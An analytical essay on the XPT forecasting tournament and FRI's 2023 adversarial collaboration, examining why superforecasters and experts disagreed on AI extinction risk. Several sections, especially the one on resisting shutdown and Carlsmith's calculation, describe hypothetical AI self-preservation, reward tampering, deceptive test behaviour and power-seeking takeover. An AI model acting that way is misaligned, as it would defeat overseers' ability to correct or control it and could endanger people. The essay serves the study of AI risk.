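Many XPT participants doubted that AI powerful enough to cause a catastrophe would exist by the dates in the forecasting questions. By 2022 developers had made large gains by training bigger models on more data. Some teams expected that approach to stop producing such gains before AGI, which would then require a breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. They also noted that earlier predictions of AGI, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil's, had failed.

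A poor forecasting record is a reason to distrust all predicted dates, including late ones. Participants who gave higher probabilities replied that AI had recently been improving faster than forecasters predicted, and progress since 2022 has strengthened their reply.

The breakthrough argument has to account for a large gap between forecasts. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* puts the superforecasters' answers into a model from the research group Epoch that extrapolates from existing methods. The model gives a 53% chance of TAI by 2070, while the superforecasters' direct answer was 3.75%. Cotra's model also gives a much higher forecast than their own. Anyone who accepts the inputs to Epoch's model and still believes the direct answer must think the model leaves out some large obstacle.

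By 2023 the skeptics no longer relied much on doubts that powerful AI would arrive. Their median forecast was a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100. They argued instead that the last few percent might include essential tasks, that robots would lag behind software, and that people might choose not to use the technology. The median skeptic gave a 20.4% chance that powerful AI would exist by 2100 without being widely deployed, compared with 4% for the concerned group. In a chain that starts at 90%, four more steps of about 19% each reduce the total to 0.12%. So most of the skeptics' optimism must concern what happens after powerful AI exists.

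### What an AI would want

An AI could have a vast range of goals, and skeptics saw no reason to think many of them would require killing people. It might be benevolent, or have no interest in humans. Gus put the chance that a sentient AI would seek human extinction at 15%, and guessed that some other skeptics would find that high. Ash added that violence takes a lot of effort and puts the attacker at risk, which is why predators are careful about when they attack. XPT teams suggested that an AI that needed resources might look for them in space.

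This argument lowers the forecast for catastrophe as well as extinction. It works best against an AI that hates people, which few of the concerned participants had in mind. They worried more about an indifferent AI that kills people because they might switch it off or because it wants resources they are using. In response to the point about space, Xander, from the concerned group, argued that an AI would be shortest of resources when it started to expand beyond Earth, so it would have little reason to leave Earth's resources to humans.

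### Warnings and defenses

Skeptics expected dangerous AI to cause visible trouble before it could cause a catastrophe. James compared society to an immune system and expected governments and companies to respond if an AI did serious harm, so James wouldn't raise a forecast for 2100 merely because something bad happened by 2030. XPT teams expected regulation, growing investment in AI safety, and AI systems to help find and fix security flaws. Several doubted that anyone would give an AI control of nuclear weapons. Dean thought that deceiving people would use up resources and make an AI perform worse, so developers would tend to detect deceptive systems and prefer honest ones.

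If this argument is right, every bad outcome is less likely, including catastrophes far short of extinction. It is also the argument with some evidence from the concerned camp. Three participants in that camp lowered their forecasts during the 2023 study because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than those participants expected.

Riley, also in the concerned group, replied that regulation usually arrives years after the first problems, and that governments have handled nuclear weapons and climate change badly despite decades of warnings. Companies and countries in a race also have reasons to ignore small accidents. One XPT team worried that with a sufficiently powerful system, people may not get many more chances if the first attempt fails.

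The immune system comparison holds only if the first infection is survivable and there is time to recover before the next. If several years separate the first serious incident from an AI that nobody can stop, James is probably right to expect a strong response. If the gap is a few weeks, or if early systems hide what they can do, there may be no useful warning. The skeptics had good reasons to expect people to react, but weaker reasons to think AI would develop slowly enough for the reaction to work.

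James also described a "warning paradox". Forecasters like him may give low probabilities partly because they trust worried researchers to do their work, while the researchers may give high ones partly because they fear that people like him will ignore them. On that view, a forecast of 0.1% doesn't mean that safety research is unnecessary, because the forecast depends on people doing it.

### Killing all but 5,000 people

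The XPT defined extinction as a fall in the human population to below 5,000, or about one in 1.6 million of the people alive today. A virus that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave 8 million survivors, and one that killed 99.99% would leave 800,000, so neither would come close to causing extinction by that definition.

XPT teams named places where survivors might be. One team counted about two million people living in the Sahara and roughly ten thousand in uncontacted tribes, so the tribes alone would be enough to keep humanity above the extinction threshold. In the 2023 study, Ike estimated that more than 7 million people in Papua New Guinea live by subsistence farming in rural areas. Claire mentioned Iqaluit, a Canadian Arctic town of nearly 10,000 reachable only by air or sea. People would also fight back, with armies, intelligence agencies and perhaps other AI systems.

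Another argument for low probabilities is that an AI may have no motive to kill everyone. People in a mountain farming village can't switch off a data center, and one XPT team thought an AI would have no more reason to exterminate them than to exterminate the world's raccoons. Kim argued that a weak AI might need to eliminate humanity for its own safety but would probably fail, while an AI powerful enough to succeed would have little to fear from us.

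Concerned participants answered that what is hard for people may take an advanced AI few resources. Pascal asked Flint whether it would matter if extermination took less than 0.1% of an AI's resources. Flint said it would, and so did Claire, who had been comparing humans to ants, which people mostly leave alone. The disagreement about villages and islands then became one about how much power AI will eventually have, and Pascal estimated when extermination might take so small a share of its resources. If AI made the world economy grow by 15% a year for thirty years, to about 66 times its starting size, Pascal still thought so small a share unlikely without radically new technology. At 30% a year, the economy would be more than 2,600 times as large, and Pascal thought it fairly likely.

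An AI might also kill remote populations without looking for them. One XPT team imagined a system that lowers the amount of oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, which would endanger people however far they live from a city. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI could also hunt down survivors.

The difficulty of reaching remote populations matters a great deal for extinction but very little for catastrophe. An XPT catastrophe requires about 800 million deaths, or 10% of humanity, and an AI could cause that many in large cities alone. One team argued that killing even 10% would be a huge logistical task. That's true, but a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill that many without anyone having to track down the last survivors.

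To test how much the difficulty of killing everyone affected forecasts, the 2023 study asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median skeptic gave this 1%, about eight times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe, so skeptics did see a big difference between killing most people and destroying humanity. The concerned group gave it 32%, compared with 20% for existential catastrophe. Their forecast was still 32 times the skeptics', for an event that could leave as many as 3 billion people alive. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that the disagreement is about more than whether a small number of people would survive.

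Skeptics differed a lot on how much more likely it was that over 60% of people would die than that nearly everyone would. Dean put the probabilities at 2.1% and 1.5%, so he thought most disasters that killed over 60% of people would kill nearly everyone. Hank thought the smaller toll was four or five times as likely as the larger one, since crop failure or an attack on electronics could cause it without any science-fiction weapon.

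### Low forecasts, large budgets

Superforecasters still prioritized AI despite their low forecasts. They gave it the largest share of the extra money and researchers that FRI asked them to divide. They put it second only once, behind nuclear weapons, in the later version of the $50 billion question. Hadshar points out that both groups gave AI a smaller percentage of the $50 billion than of the extra money or researchers.

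Even a small probability of extinction can justify a large budget. In a population of 8 billion, a 0.38% chance of extinction means about 30 million expected deaths, not counting people who would have been born later.

Some skeptics objected to the label for this reason. Gus said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and Blake, also a skeptic, claimed to be "risk concerned". The skeptics were also much more likely than the concerned group to name caution about unlikely disasters among the best arguments for worrying about AI. Claire did so despite putting the chance of an AI existential catastrophe at one in a billion. Another skeptic thought that a 1% chance of AI killing 60% of humanity warranted the same policies as a 25% chance, because both were far too high.

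## The case for high probabilities

Forecasters who gave AI catastrophe a high probability worried that people might use AI to make or launch weapons, or might lose control of a system that pursues goals of its own. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report written at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith (2021) worries more about this loss of control than about an ordinary industrial accident. Radioactive contamination, he writes, is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas a capable AI with the wrong goals might work against the people trying to contain it.

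### Progress that may speed itself up

The XPT teams Hadshar quotes wrote in 2022, so their examples are old. One team was struck that the language model GPT-3 could do simple arithmetic without being programmed to. A forecaster on another team listed that year's best systems for language, mathematics, programming and images, and thought most researchers a decade earlier would have considered any of them very unlikely to exist by 2022. The forecaster concluded that anyone who was sure general AI was still far off must be very confident in their own theory of intelligence.

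The same team cited a forecasting tournament on the website Hypermind, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most AI benchmarks but overestimated it on the only one related to safety. The team reasonably called this an isolated data point, but it fits the concern that AI capabilities are advancing faster than safety.

AI might also speed up AI research. One team guessed that computing power or algorithmic efficiency would have to grow by another 5 to 15 orders of magnitude before AI contributed enough to its own development to start a feedback loop. In the 2023 study, Xander estimated that efficiency was improving tenfold every two years and that rising spending was adding another factor of ten. Efficiency gains alone would cover the team's range in 10 to 30 years, well before 2100. Both trends together would cover it in 5 to 15 years, but they can't both last that long, because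 five tenfold increases in spending would turn a $100 million project into a $10 trillion one.

A fast feedback loop would leave society less time to react to early accidents, but speed doesn't explain why an AI would be hostile.

### Why an AI might resist shutdown

The concerned participants' explanation was instrumental convergence. Rosenberg and colleagues define this as a hypothesized tendency for intelligent agents to develop similar sub-goals even when their ultimate goals are very different. An agent can achieve almost any goal more easily if it stays in operation, keeps its current objectives, becomes more capable, and acquires better technology and more resources.

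Carlsmith gives the example of an AI that manages the electrical grid for two towns. Because of a flaw in its objectives, it sends power only to town A during certain storms. That could be very harmful to town B, but it wouldn't threaten humanity. The system would be much more dangerous if it hacked into other computers to plan its deliveries better, or stopped its operators from removing it. Both would help it get electricity to town A.

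Researchers at OpenAI saw a simple version of this when they trained two teams of AI players to play hide-and-seek. They rewarded the hiders for staying out of sight and the seekers for finding them, but gave neither team a reward for touching the blocks and ramps in the environment. The hiders learned to barricade their room with blocks. The seekers learned to use a ramp to get in, and the hiders then learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith cautions that the environment was very simple and that it isn't clear how much planning was involved. The experiment shows that AI can learn to control useful objects as a means to another goal, but it doesn't show that AI would resist its makers.

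One XPT team described how an AI system might come to resist human control. A system trained to maximize a reward may find it easier to tamper with the reward than to do the work. People who noticed would want to reprogram the system or switch it off, so it could protect its reward only by stopping them. The team's AI expert thought this would probably be catastrophic. A system strong enough to win would cause a catastrophe, but a weaker one would lose, and its attempt would warn people of the danger.

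A common objection is that many intelligent people have no interest in power. Carlsmith replies that few people would devote their lives to founding a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check. People may refrain from seeking power largely because it is hard to get, and an AI much more capable than its rivals could get it easily.

He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train away the tendency. They will presumably select against any power-seeking they can observe, and a system might then plan skillfully toward a flawed goal and never consider taking control. He suspects this would be hard to achieve, but he also thinks instrumental convergence is one of the points where his abstractions are most likely to be misleading.

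Thorstad (2026) is more critical, arguing in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that the case for existential risk needs a strong version of the instrumental convergence thesis, and that none of the thesis's leading defenses establishes one. Showing that power is useful for most goals is much easier than showing that AI systems will pursue it until humanity has none. Someone who gives extinction a 3% chance can accept much of this criticism and still think the strong version might be true. The criticism is a bigger problem for anyone who gives existential catastrophe a 50% chance.

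### Getting the goals right under pressure

Developers could avoid the problem through alignment, which means building systems whose objectives match what the developers intend. With current methods, they search for systems that score well on some measure of behavior, but neither directly control nor understand the objectives behind it. A system that behaves well in tests because it shares its developers' aims can look the same as one that behaves well in order to be released. Carlsmith thinks such deception is possible but requires fairly specific conditions. The system would have to care about what happens after its release, have enough to gain from the deception, and fool people who were looking for it.

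Riley, one of the concerned participants, called human survival and autonomy a "very narrow and delicate target" and expected our existence to be less than optimal for an AI aimed at anything else. Stella argued that alignment is probably hard because many very competent people had worked on it and made very limited progress. That is decent evidence, although in 2023 these people could not yet work on systems as powerful as the ones they were worried about.

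Solving the technical problem may not be enough either. If a safe method costs more or makes an AI less capable, developers who use it fall behind those who don't. Zoe expected coordination to become harder as governments came to see advanced AI as a strategic advantage. Teshi thought the leading companies were already skipping simple precautions.

An XPT team warned that "all it takes is one careless actor". Suppose ten developers can each build a dangerous system, and each independently has a 95% chance of being careful enough. The chance that all ten are careful enough is only about 60%. Other people, and perhaps other AI systems, might contain the damage from a careless developer, but a hostile system might need to get past them only once. A constant risk of 0.16% a year, or about one in 600, adds up to the experts' 12% over the 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The annual risk might fall if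 people learned from each failed attempt, or rise as the systems improved.

XPT teams expected people to hand over important decisions to AI because doing so is efficient and convenient, so an AI may not have to seize control. One team thought this could happen gradually even with nuclear weapons, as armed forces gave AI a larger role in decisions so they could respond faster to a suspected attack. Another team thought people might discount the threat from AI because it sounds strange, or neglect it because cancer and car accidents are more immediate.

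### From weapons to extinction

Many of the routes to mass death that XPT teams described require neither AGI nor an AI with hostile goals. Someone could use AI to develop a pathogen and release it deliberately or by accident. Narrow AI systems could fail while controlling energy, food supplies or weapons. One team thought strong control over supply chains would be enough to do major harm, given how much disruption COVID-19 caused. Another imagined a military cyberweapon that passes a test in which it has to launch nuclear weapons, then decides to prove itself in a real attack on May Day.

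The teams also saw practical obstacles. One team noted that creating a new pathogen takes a lot of laboratory work as well as intelligence, and doubted that anyone could design, build and deploy one that would kill 10% of humanity.

The superforecasters' medians imply that fewer than 2% of nuclear or engineered-pathogen catastrophes would end in extinction. Misuse and accidents can therefore account for part of the experts' 12% forecast of AI catastrophe, but for a much smaller share of their 3% forecast of AI extinction.

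The teams' extinction scenarios mostly involved AI that people could no longer control. Such an AI might keep killing because it saw the survivors as a threat, or make the planet uninhabitable while doing something else. One team described an AI that pursues an ever larger numerical reward and converts all available matter into computers to keep counting it. Another suggested that an AI might cool the Earth because servers run better in the cold, though cooling only the servers would be far cheaper. Rival AI systems might also wipe people out while fighting each other for control of the future. Some forecasters answered the objection that killing everyone is too difficult by arguing that AGI could invent technologies nobody has thought of yet, which may be true but is almost impossible to put a probability on.

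### Which precedents count

The skeptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly. Pascal replied that such base rates are of little help if AGI is transformative enough to make the economy grow by 15% a year. Wesley argued more modestly that different sets of precedents suggest different starting probabilities, so nobody should begin with extreme confidence. This argument counts against starting at 90% as well as at 0.1%.

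As a precedent, the concerned group cited the many large mammals that died out when humans reached new continents. These participants feared that humanity could fare as badly beside a more intelligent AI. Carlsmith later summed up his own case by saying that people are learning to build "something akin to a second advanced species". In his 2021 report, though, he calls the similar comparison between humans and chimpanzees far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much smarter than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. They also did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the AI systems they build. One concerned participant lowered their forecast during the 2023 study after learning more about how often other species had gone extinct once humans arose.

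### Carlsmith's calculation

The XPT's question materials mentioned Carlsmith's estimate, according to a participant who commented on Hadshar's post. The estimate concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power would help them, and can outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. Each percentage below is his probability that a step happens by 2070, assuming the earlier steps have happened.

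| Step | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems at a feasible cost | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power in unintended ways but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
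| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was unsure how hard it would be to build safe versions because a system doesn't have to be safe in every conceivable situation, only in those it encounters. He gave a 35% chance that damage would stay below $1 trillion, mainly because he expected smaller failures to give people warning. In May 2022, a month before the XPT began, he added a note raising his overall estimate from 5% to more than 10%, but he gave no new figures for the separate steps.

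Carlsmith's running total of about 14% after four steps measures something different from the XPT's forecasts of catastrophe, although Hadshar lists them side by side and the total is close to the experts' 12%. A trillion dollars of damage need not involve many deaths. Carlsmith cites estimates of $770 billion for the Chernobyl disaster and $16 trillion for COVID-19 in the United States, and neither killed close to a tenth of humanity. His figure also stops at 2070 and leaves out people misusing AI. His final 5% is not a forecast of extinction either, because people could lose all power and remain alive.

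Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of successive steps, much as the skeptics do, and he knows this method can push estimates too low. As a check, he regrouped his argument into three steps with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This check is weak because he deliberately kept the two sets of figures consistent. His result ranges from about 1% with low inputs to about 40% with high ones.

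Someone who agreed with most of his inputs could still reach a much higher figure. If the probabilities for the difficulty of building safe systems and for full disempowerment were each 80% instead of 40%, the result would be about 21%, close to the concerned group's final median of 20% for existential catastrophe by 2100. Final forecasts within that group ranged from 2.4% to 55%.

Skeptics distrusted this style of reasoning. Gus objected to assessing risk from thought experiments instead of evidence, and Blake compared the fears to those about the Y2K computer bug. Stella, who was on the concerned side, stated the objection most clearly when Rosenberg and colleagues asked her to summarize the skeptics' best arguments. She said the case for concern relied on vague terms such as "intelligence" and on long chains of reasoning with no direct evidence, and that arguments of this type are often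 wrong.

Carlsmith shares some of these doubts. He feels that his scenario is "a very specific way things could go", and that such visions of the future usually turn out wrong. He also warns that the meaning of a word like "planning" can shift during the argument. An AI might plan well enough to count as one of his powerful systems but not well enough to seek power whenever it would be useful. If so, his later probabilities would be too high. The objection is weaker against the fear that someone will use AI to make a pathogen, because that doesn't require the AI to seek power. It is therefore a stronger reason to doubt the experts' forecast of extinction than their forecast of catastrophe.

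## Why four months of argument changed so little

Before seeing anyone else's answers, the median superforecaster gave AI extinction by 2100 a 0.5% chance and the median AI expert gave it 6%. By the end of the tournament, the medians had fallen to 0.38% and 3%. Karger gave these figures to Rodriguez and Harris and called persuasion "largely a wash". The table also shows the odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't.

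| Group | First forecast | Final forecast | First odds | Final odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.38% | 0.0050 | 0.0038 |
| AI experts | 6% | 3% | 0.064 | 0.031 |
| Experts' figure divided by superforecasters' | 12 | 7.9 | 12.7 | 8.1 |

The gap between the experts' and superforecasters' medians shrank from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. All of the narrowing came from the experts, whose median fell. The superforecasters' median also fell slightly, even after months of hearing the case for high probabilities.

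Karger doubts that even the experts' shift means much. It is statistically significant by the usual test, but that test treats the forecasts as independent, and the participants had been reading each other's comments for months. He also suggests that news during the tournament may have reassured the experts by showing that more people were working on AI safety. He saw some narrowing on AI extinction by 2050 and on total extinction risk too, but large gaps again remained. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, few people changed their minds "even among the most active participants".

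### What full persuasion would have taken

In Bayesian reasoning, a forecaster multiplies the odds of an event by how much more likely the new evidence is if the event will happen than if it won't. A superforecaster would have to raise the odds of AI extinction by 2100 from 0.0038 to 0.031, a factor of about eight, to move from 0.38% to the experts' 3%. That would take evidence eight times as likely to appear if AI will cause extinction by then as if it won't, such as three independent findings that are each twice as likely. For catastrophe, going from 2.13% to 12% takes a factor of just over six. Experts would need equally strong evidence in the other direction to adopt the superforecasters' view.

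A familiar argument gives a forecaster little reason to change her forecast. Suppose Nadia, an imaginary superforecaster, puts the chance that AI causes extinction at 0.38%. She knows that worried experts have talked about instrumental convergence for years, so she thinks there is a 95% chance that they will bring it up if AI is going to cause extinction, and a 90% chance if it isn't. When they do, her forecast should rise to 0.40%. She would need 39 independent pieces of evidence of that strength to reach 3%, and hearing the same argument again doesn't count as another one. Her forecast could move much further if someone told her a fact she didn't know or found a mistake in her reasoning.

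In a small survey, people who had already heard a great deal about AI extinction risk changed their estimates less after a public discussion than people who had heard only a little. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a poll of 89 people taken before and after an hour-long event at Harvard. Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, and Kestin put counterarguments to him. Of the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment and none lowered it. Their average rose by 12 percentage points. Of the 32 who had heard a great deal, three-quarters gave the same answer as before, and the average rose by three points. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their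 answer and none raised it.

This audience is a poor guide to how skeptics respond, because it had chosen to attend a talk about a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its median forecast was about 50% before the talk began. The newcomers' shift from 50% to 62% multiplied their odds by about 1.6. Even if a superforecaster's odds rose by the same factor, the forecast would go from 0.38% to only 0.62%.

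Superforecasters could also have learned from the disagreement itself. A superforecaster at 0.38% who thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the experts' 3% is the better estimate should move up to about 1%. An expert at 3% who gives the superforecasters' figure the same chance should move down only to about 2.3%. So if both groups had deferred to each other a little, the superforecasters' median should have risen well above its starting point, but it fell.

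In their 2025 journal article, Karger and colleagues say this lack of movement is puzzling if the participants were Bayesian agents weighing evidence about the distant future. One possible explanation is that many superforecasters already knew that specialists were more worried than they were and had allowed for it in their first forecasts, so they would have learned little from meeting the specialists.

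When Scott Alexander reviewed the tournament for Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, he asked whether he was obliged to change his own forecast. He had put AI extinction at 33%, far above both groups. He lowered this to between 20% and 25%, which divides his odds by between 1.5 and 2, slightly less than the change in the AI experts' median during the tournament. He went no lower because he read McCluskey's account of the superforecasters' arguments and found ones he had already heard elsewhere and rejected.

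### Dropout and effort

A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives dropout rates of 19% for superforecasters and 51% for experts. Losing half the experts makes it hard to interpret any change in their median. For example, if five experts answer 1%, 3%, 6%, 10% and 20%, their median is 6%. If the two most worried leave and the organizers remove their forecasts, the median falls to 3% even though nobody has changed their mind.

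FRI may instead have kept the last forecast of everyone who left, which seems more likely because the final AI medians cover 88 of the 89 superforecasters. In that case, the medians would understate how much a full group might have moved, because people who had left couldn't update. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that dropout was "a big problem" for measuring changes in belief. He worries less about the final numbers, because the people who stayed changed little and he thinks those who left would have changed little too. His view of those who left is a guess, since nobody recorded their later opinions.

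Some of those who stayed made little effort. One participant whom FRI counted as a superforecaster recalled that only about a third of the group joined the discussion, and that one member thought human extinction was impossible unless God decided to end the world. Another participant remembered forecasters who gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, and someone who estimated that fewer than 100 people would live in the future.

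Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, agrees that the quality varied. He says some were excellent and others were like "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He points out that critics can always say the participants in a study should have spent longer on it, and that in no earlier study of these risks did experts and superforecasters do as much work. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

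FRI's finding about its most active participants counts against a lack of effort as the main reason for the stalemate. If it were the main reason, the participants who worked hardest should have moved closer together. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the people who wrote the most may also have been the most committed to their opinions, and FRI couldn't randomly assign people to care about the discussion.

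### Too many questions

McCluskey, in the account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, thought the persuasion was "spread too thinly over 59 questions". He would have dropped most of them and concentrated on when unaligned AGI would become dangerous and how suddenly it would go from human to superhuman ability. He also recalled that the persuasion stages lasted nearly three months, although discussion mostly stopped being productive after a couple of weeks.

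Someone who spent 50 hours on the tournament and divided them evenly among 59 topics would have had about 51 minutes per topic for reading, forecasting, writing a rationale and arguing. One participant spent about 90 minutes on a single first-round forecast about pandemics.

Experts from other fields had little reason to spend the four months on AI. One biology expert later admitted going along with everyone else's AI forecasts, having nothing to add. The teams that debated AI included such people, although FRI's AI-expert medians leave them out. The same biology expert failed to persuade superforecasters about new ways of killing people with synthetic biology, partly because the tournament's rules on hazardous information limited what participants could describe. Those rules probably mattered less for AI, where the main arguments were already public.

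Karger accepts this criticism. He told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI should have asked fewer questions, and that focusing people on one topic or a smaller set would have led to better discussion. However, every team had the same long list, so the tournament can't show how much difference a shorter one would have made.

Alexander also thinks many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months of discussion, alongside a dozen other questions, wasn't enough for even a smart person to absorb them. One of his readers replied that a ten-year-old can follow the basic argument and that the superforecasters simply found it implausible. The low forecasts are consistent with both explanations. But if the arguments were new to many superforecasters, they should at least have started to move toward the experts, and their median moved away from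 them.

### Comment threads and teams

Damien Laird, another participant, could recall many conversations in which both people learned something and changed their beliefs, but none in a comment thread where people reply hours or days later. During the tournament he kept wanting to set up a chat server and calls to work out why people disagreed. He recognized that calls would have been hard to organize and harder for researchers to analyze than written comments.

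Another participant said that replies often took more than a week, by which time this person had forgotten the original reasoning and had to reconstruct it from notes. Other people had written their notes in a hurry, which made them hard to follow. The team consisted of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and this participant thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

Others had a better experience. One found that most of the best discussions came in the later stages, after many people had lost interest. McCluskey also made progress with a forecaster who thought it a great mystery how an AI could ever understand causality. He pointed this person to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed mathematical methods for reasoning about causes, and the forecaster came to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that this person had several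 similar doubts that they never got around to discussing.

Karger saw the same contrast between questions. Sometimes one participant pointed out a fact that another had forgotten, and the other agreed and updated. In other threads, an expert cited Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, a superforecaster replied that these were one philosopher's opinions and not evidence, and neither persuaded the other. Written comments could evidently convey a fact or a reference, but they worked badly when participants disagreed about whose judgment to trust, though a video call might not have settled that either.

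One participant wondered whether starting in separate teams gave superforecasters and experts strong team identities and made both sides more stubborn. This is plausible, because each group heard its own side's arguments first. But the expert teams drew on every field, so they hardly shared a single view of AI. It is also difficult to feel much loyalty to a dozen people known only by their usernames. To measure the effect, FRI would have had to mix some of the teams from the start and compare them with the others.

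Loyalties from outside the tournament may have mattered more. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. The experts were therefore more likely than the superforecasters to have heard the case for concern from friends and colleagues well before 2022.

### Would machine-learning specialists have helped?

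McCluskey thought he knew as much about AI risk as any of the experts he dealt with, none of whom seemed to know much about machine learning. Many superforecasters suspected that the latest advances were the kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. He couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed, and he admits that in 2022 he had little evidence he could put into words. He guesses that about half of the remaining disagreement concerned how powerful AI would become this century.

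A skeptical participant complained instead that, in their experience, most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and hadn't engaged with serious criticism of their arguments. Both complaints suggest that specialists would have improved the discussion, but McCluskey expected them to support concern about AI, while the skeptic thought they would undermine it.

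A later survey suggests that AI specialists would have been divided in the same way. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two camps, one that saw AI as a controllable tool and another that saw it as an uncontrollable agent. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. If more such experts had joined the tournament, the central argument would have been new to more participants. Some might have changed their forecasts substantially after hearing it, but it is impossible to know how many.

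Specialists would have been most useful on the near-term progress of AI systems, where the two groups disagreed little. According to FRI's report, in a passage that Astral Codex Ten reproduces, their forecasts for three AI benchmarks in 2030 showed little or no separation. Their forecasts of extinction still differed eightfold, so expertise on benchmarks would not have been enough to resolve that disagreement.

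### Published estimates near 5%

The materials FRI gave participants for the AI questions listed seven earlier estimates of the risk. Four were 5%, one was 10%, one was 0.05% and one was a range from zero to 10%. A critic of the results suggested that the experts had anchored on this list, keeping their forecasts close to the numbers they were shown. One participant, who gave AI extinction a 22% chance, suspected that many others saw Ord's and Carlsmith's estimates as the highest respectable ones and didn't want to exceed them. Another participant estimated that about an eighth of their group had copied Carlsmith's chain of steps with their own numbers.

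The experts' first median of 6% fits this suggestion well. FRI's survey of the public also showed that the way a question is presented can strongly affect the answers. But anchoring better explains where the experts started than why persuasion failed. The most common figure on the list was 5%, yet superforecasters read the same list and started at 0.5%. The experts then moved away from 5% during the tournament, when anchoring should have kept them close to it.

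The forecasts may also resemble the earlier estimates simply because similar people made both. The earlier estimates came from people who studied AI risk, and many of FRI's AI experts studied it too. FRI could have distinguished this from copying by showing some participants a different list, or no list, before their first forecast.

### Rewards and distant deadlines

Reciprocal scoring gave participants no reason to change their own forecasts of AI extinction. Someone who came to believe the risk was 2% but expected the superforecasters to stay at 0.4% could earn the bonus by predicting 0.4%. A participant skilled at predicting a group's forecast might even prefer that the group not change it.

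FRI's prizes for useful comments pushed in the other direction. Alexander largely dismissed bad incentives as an explanation for the low forecasts, partly because so little of the money depended on those forecasts. FRI did pay for accuracy on the short-run questions, and Karger still saw very little convergence on them. This is some evidence that bad incentives don't explain the lack of convergence, but it isn't a clean test, because the two groups disagreed less about the short run and had less room to converge.

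The lack of feedback may have mattered more than the money. Alexander notes that if humanity is still around in 2100, its survival will be little evidence of whether 3% or 0.4% was the better forecast. Survival has a 97% chance on one view and a 99.6% chance on the other, so it would shift the odds between them by less than 3%. Karger and colleagues suggest that, without feedback, participants looked for evidence that confirmed their beliefs, and did so more freely the further away the risk of an embarrassing result was.

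They offer two findings in support. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how high other participants' long-run forecasts of AI risk would be. The second finding is stronger evidence, because it shows that they misjudged opinions they had been paid to predict. Karger himself gave an innocent explanation for the first in his interview. The start of an exponential curve looks much like a flat line, so someone who expects rapid change later could sincerely make ordinary forecasts for the next few years. Both findings concern the worried participants, so neither explains why superforecasters, whose median was lower, didn't raise their forecasts.

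The disagreement may have persisted partly because it wasn't only about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute found that people who gave higher probabilities for AI risk also tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. Karger thinks this may reflect a general belief about how fragile or resilient the world is. Someone who expects societies to recover from almost any shock could accept every technical point about deceptive AI and still give extinction a very low probability. The correlation could also arise because some forecasters expect AI to help people make pathogens or start wars, which would raise all three of their forecasts.

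For a study of nuclear risk that was under way in 2024, FRI surveyed 100 experts rather than holding months of online discussion, because first forecasts had been so close to final ones and fewer people drop out of a survey. For AI, it instead tried to improve the argument in the 2023 study, by keeping to a single subject and giving participants much more help in finding exactly where they disagreed.

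## What the 2023 adversarial collaboration found

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree run a study together, and they have to describe each other's views fairly and agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. FRI ran one on AI risk from 1 April to 31 May 2023, with eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants. Their forecasts again changed little after two months of argument. The skeptics' median forecast for an AI existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

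The groups' forecasts were much closer when FRI asked about a longer period and more kinds of harm. The median skeptic gave a 30% chance of at least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, and the median concerned participant gave 40%.

The Forecasting Research Institute announced these results in March 2024. The subtitle of its full report refers to the "potential and pitfalls" of adversarial collaboration, while the subtitle of the journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025, in *Risk Analysis*), mentions only its "limits".

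### How FRI chose the two groups

FRI picked the skeptics from people who had put the probability of AI extinction below 1% in the XPT and whose written reasoning had impressed its staff or other participants. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the concerned group, FRI looked for people likely to put the probability of an AI existential catastrophe above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, recommended the first candidates. FRI then searched more widely among AI safety researchers and generalists at research groups such as Epoch and Rethink Priorities. Several of the people it chose had good public records on short-run forecasts.

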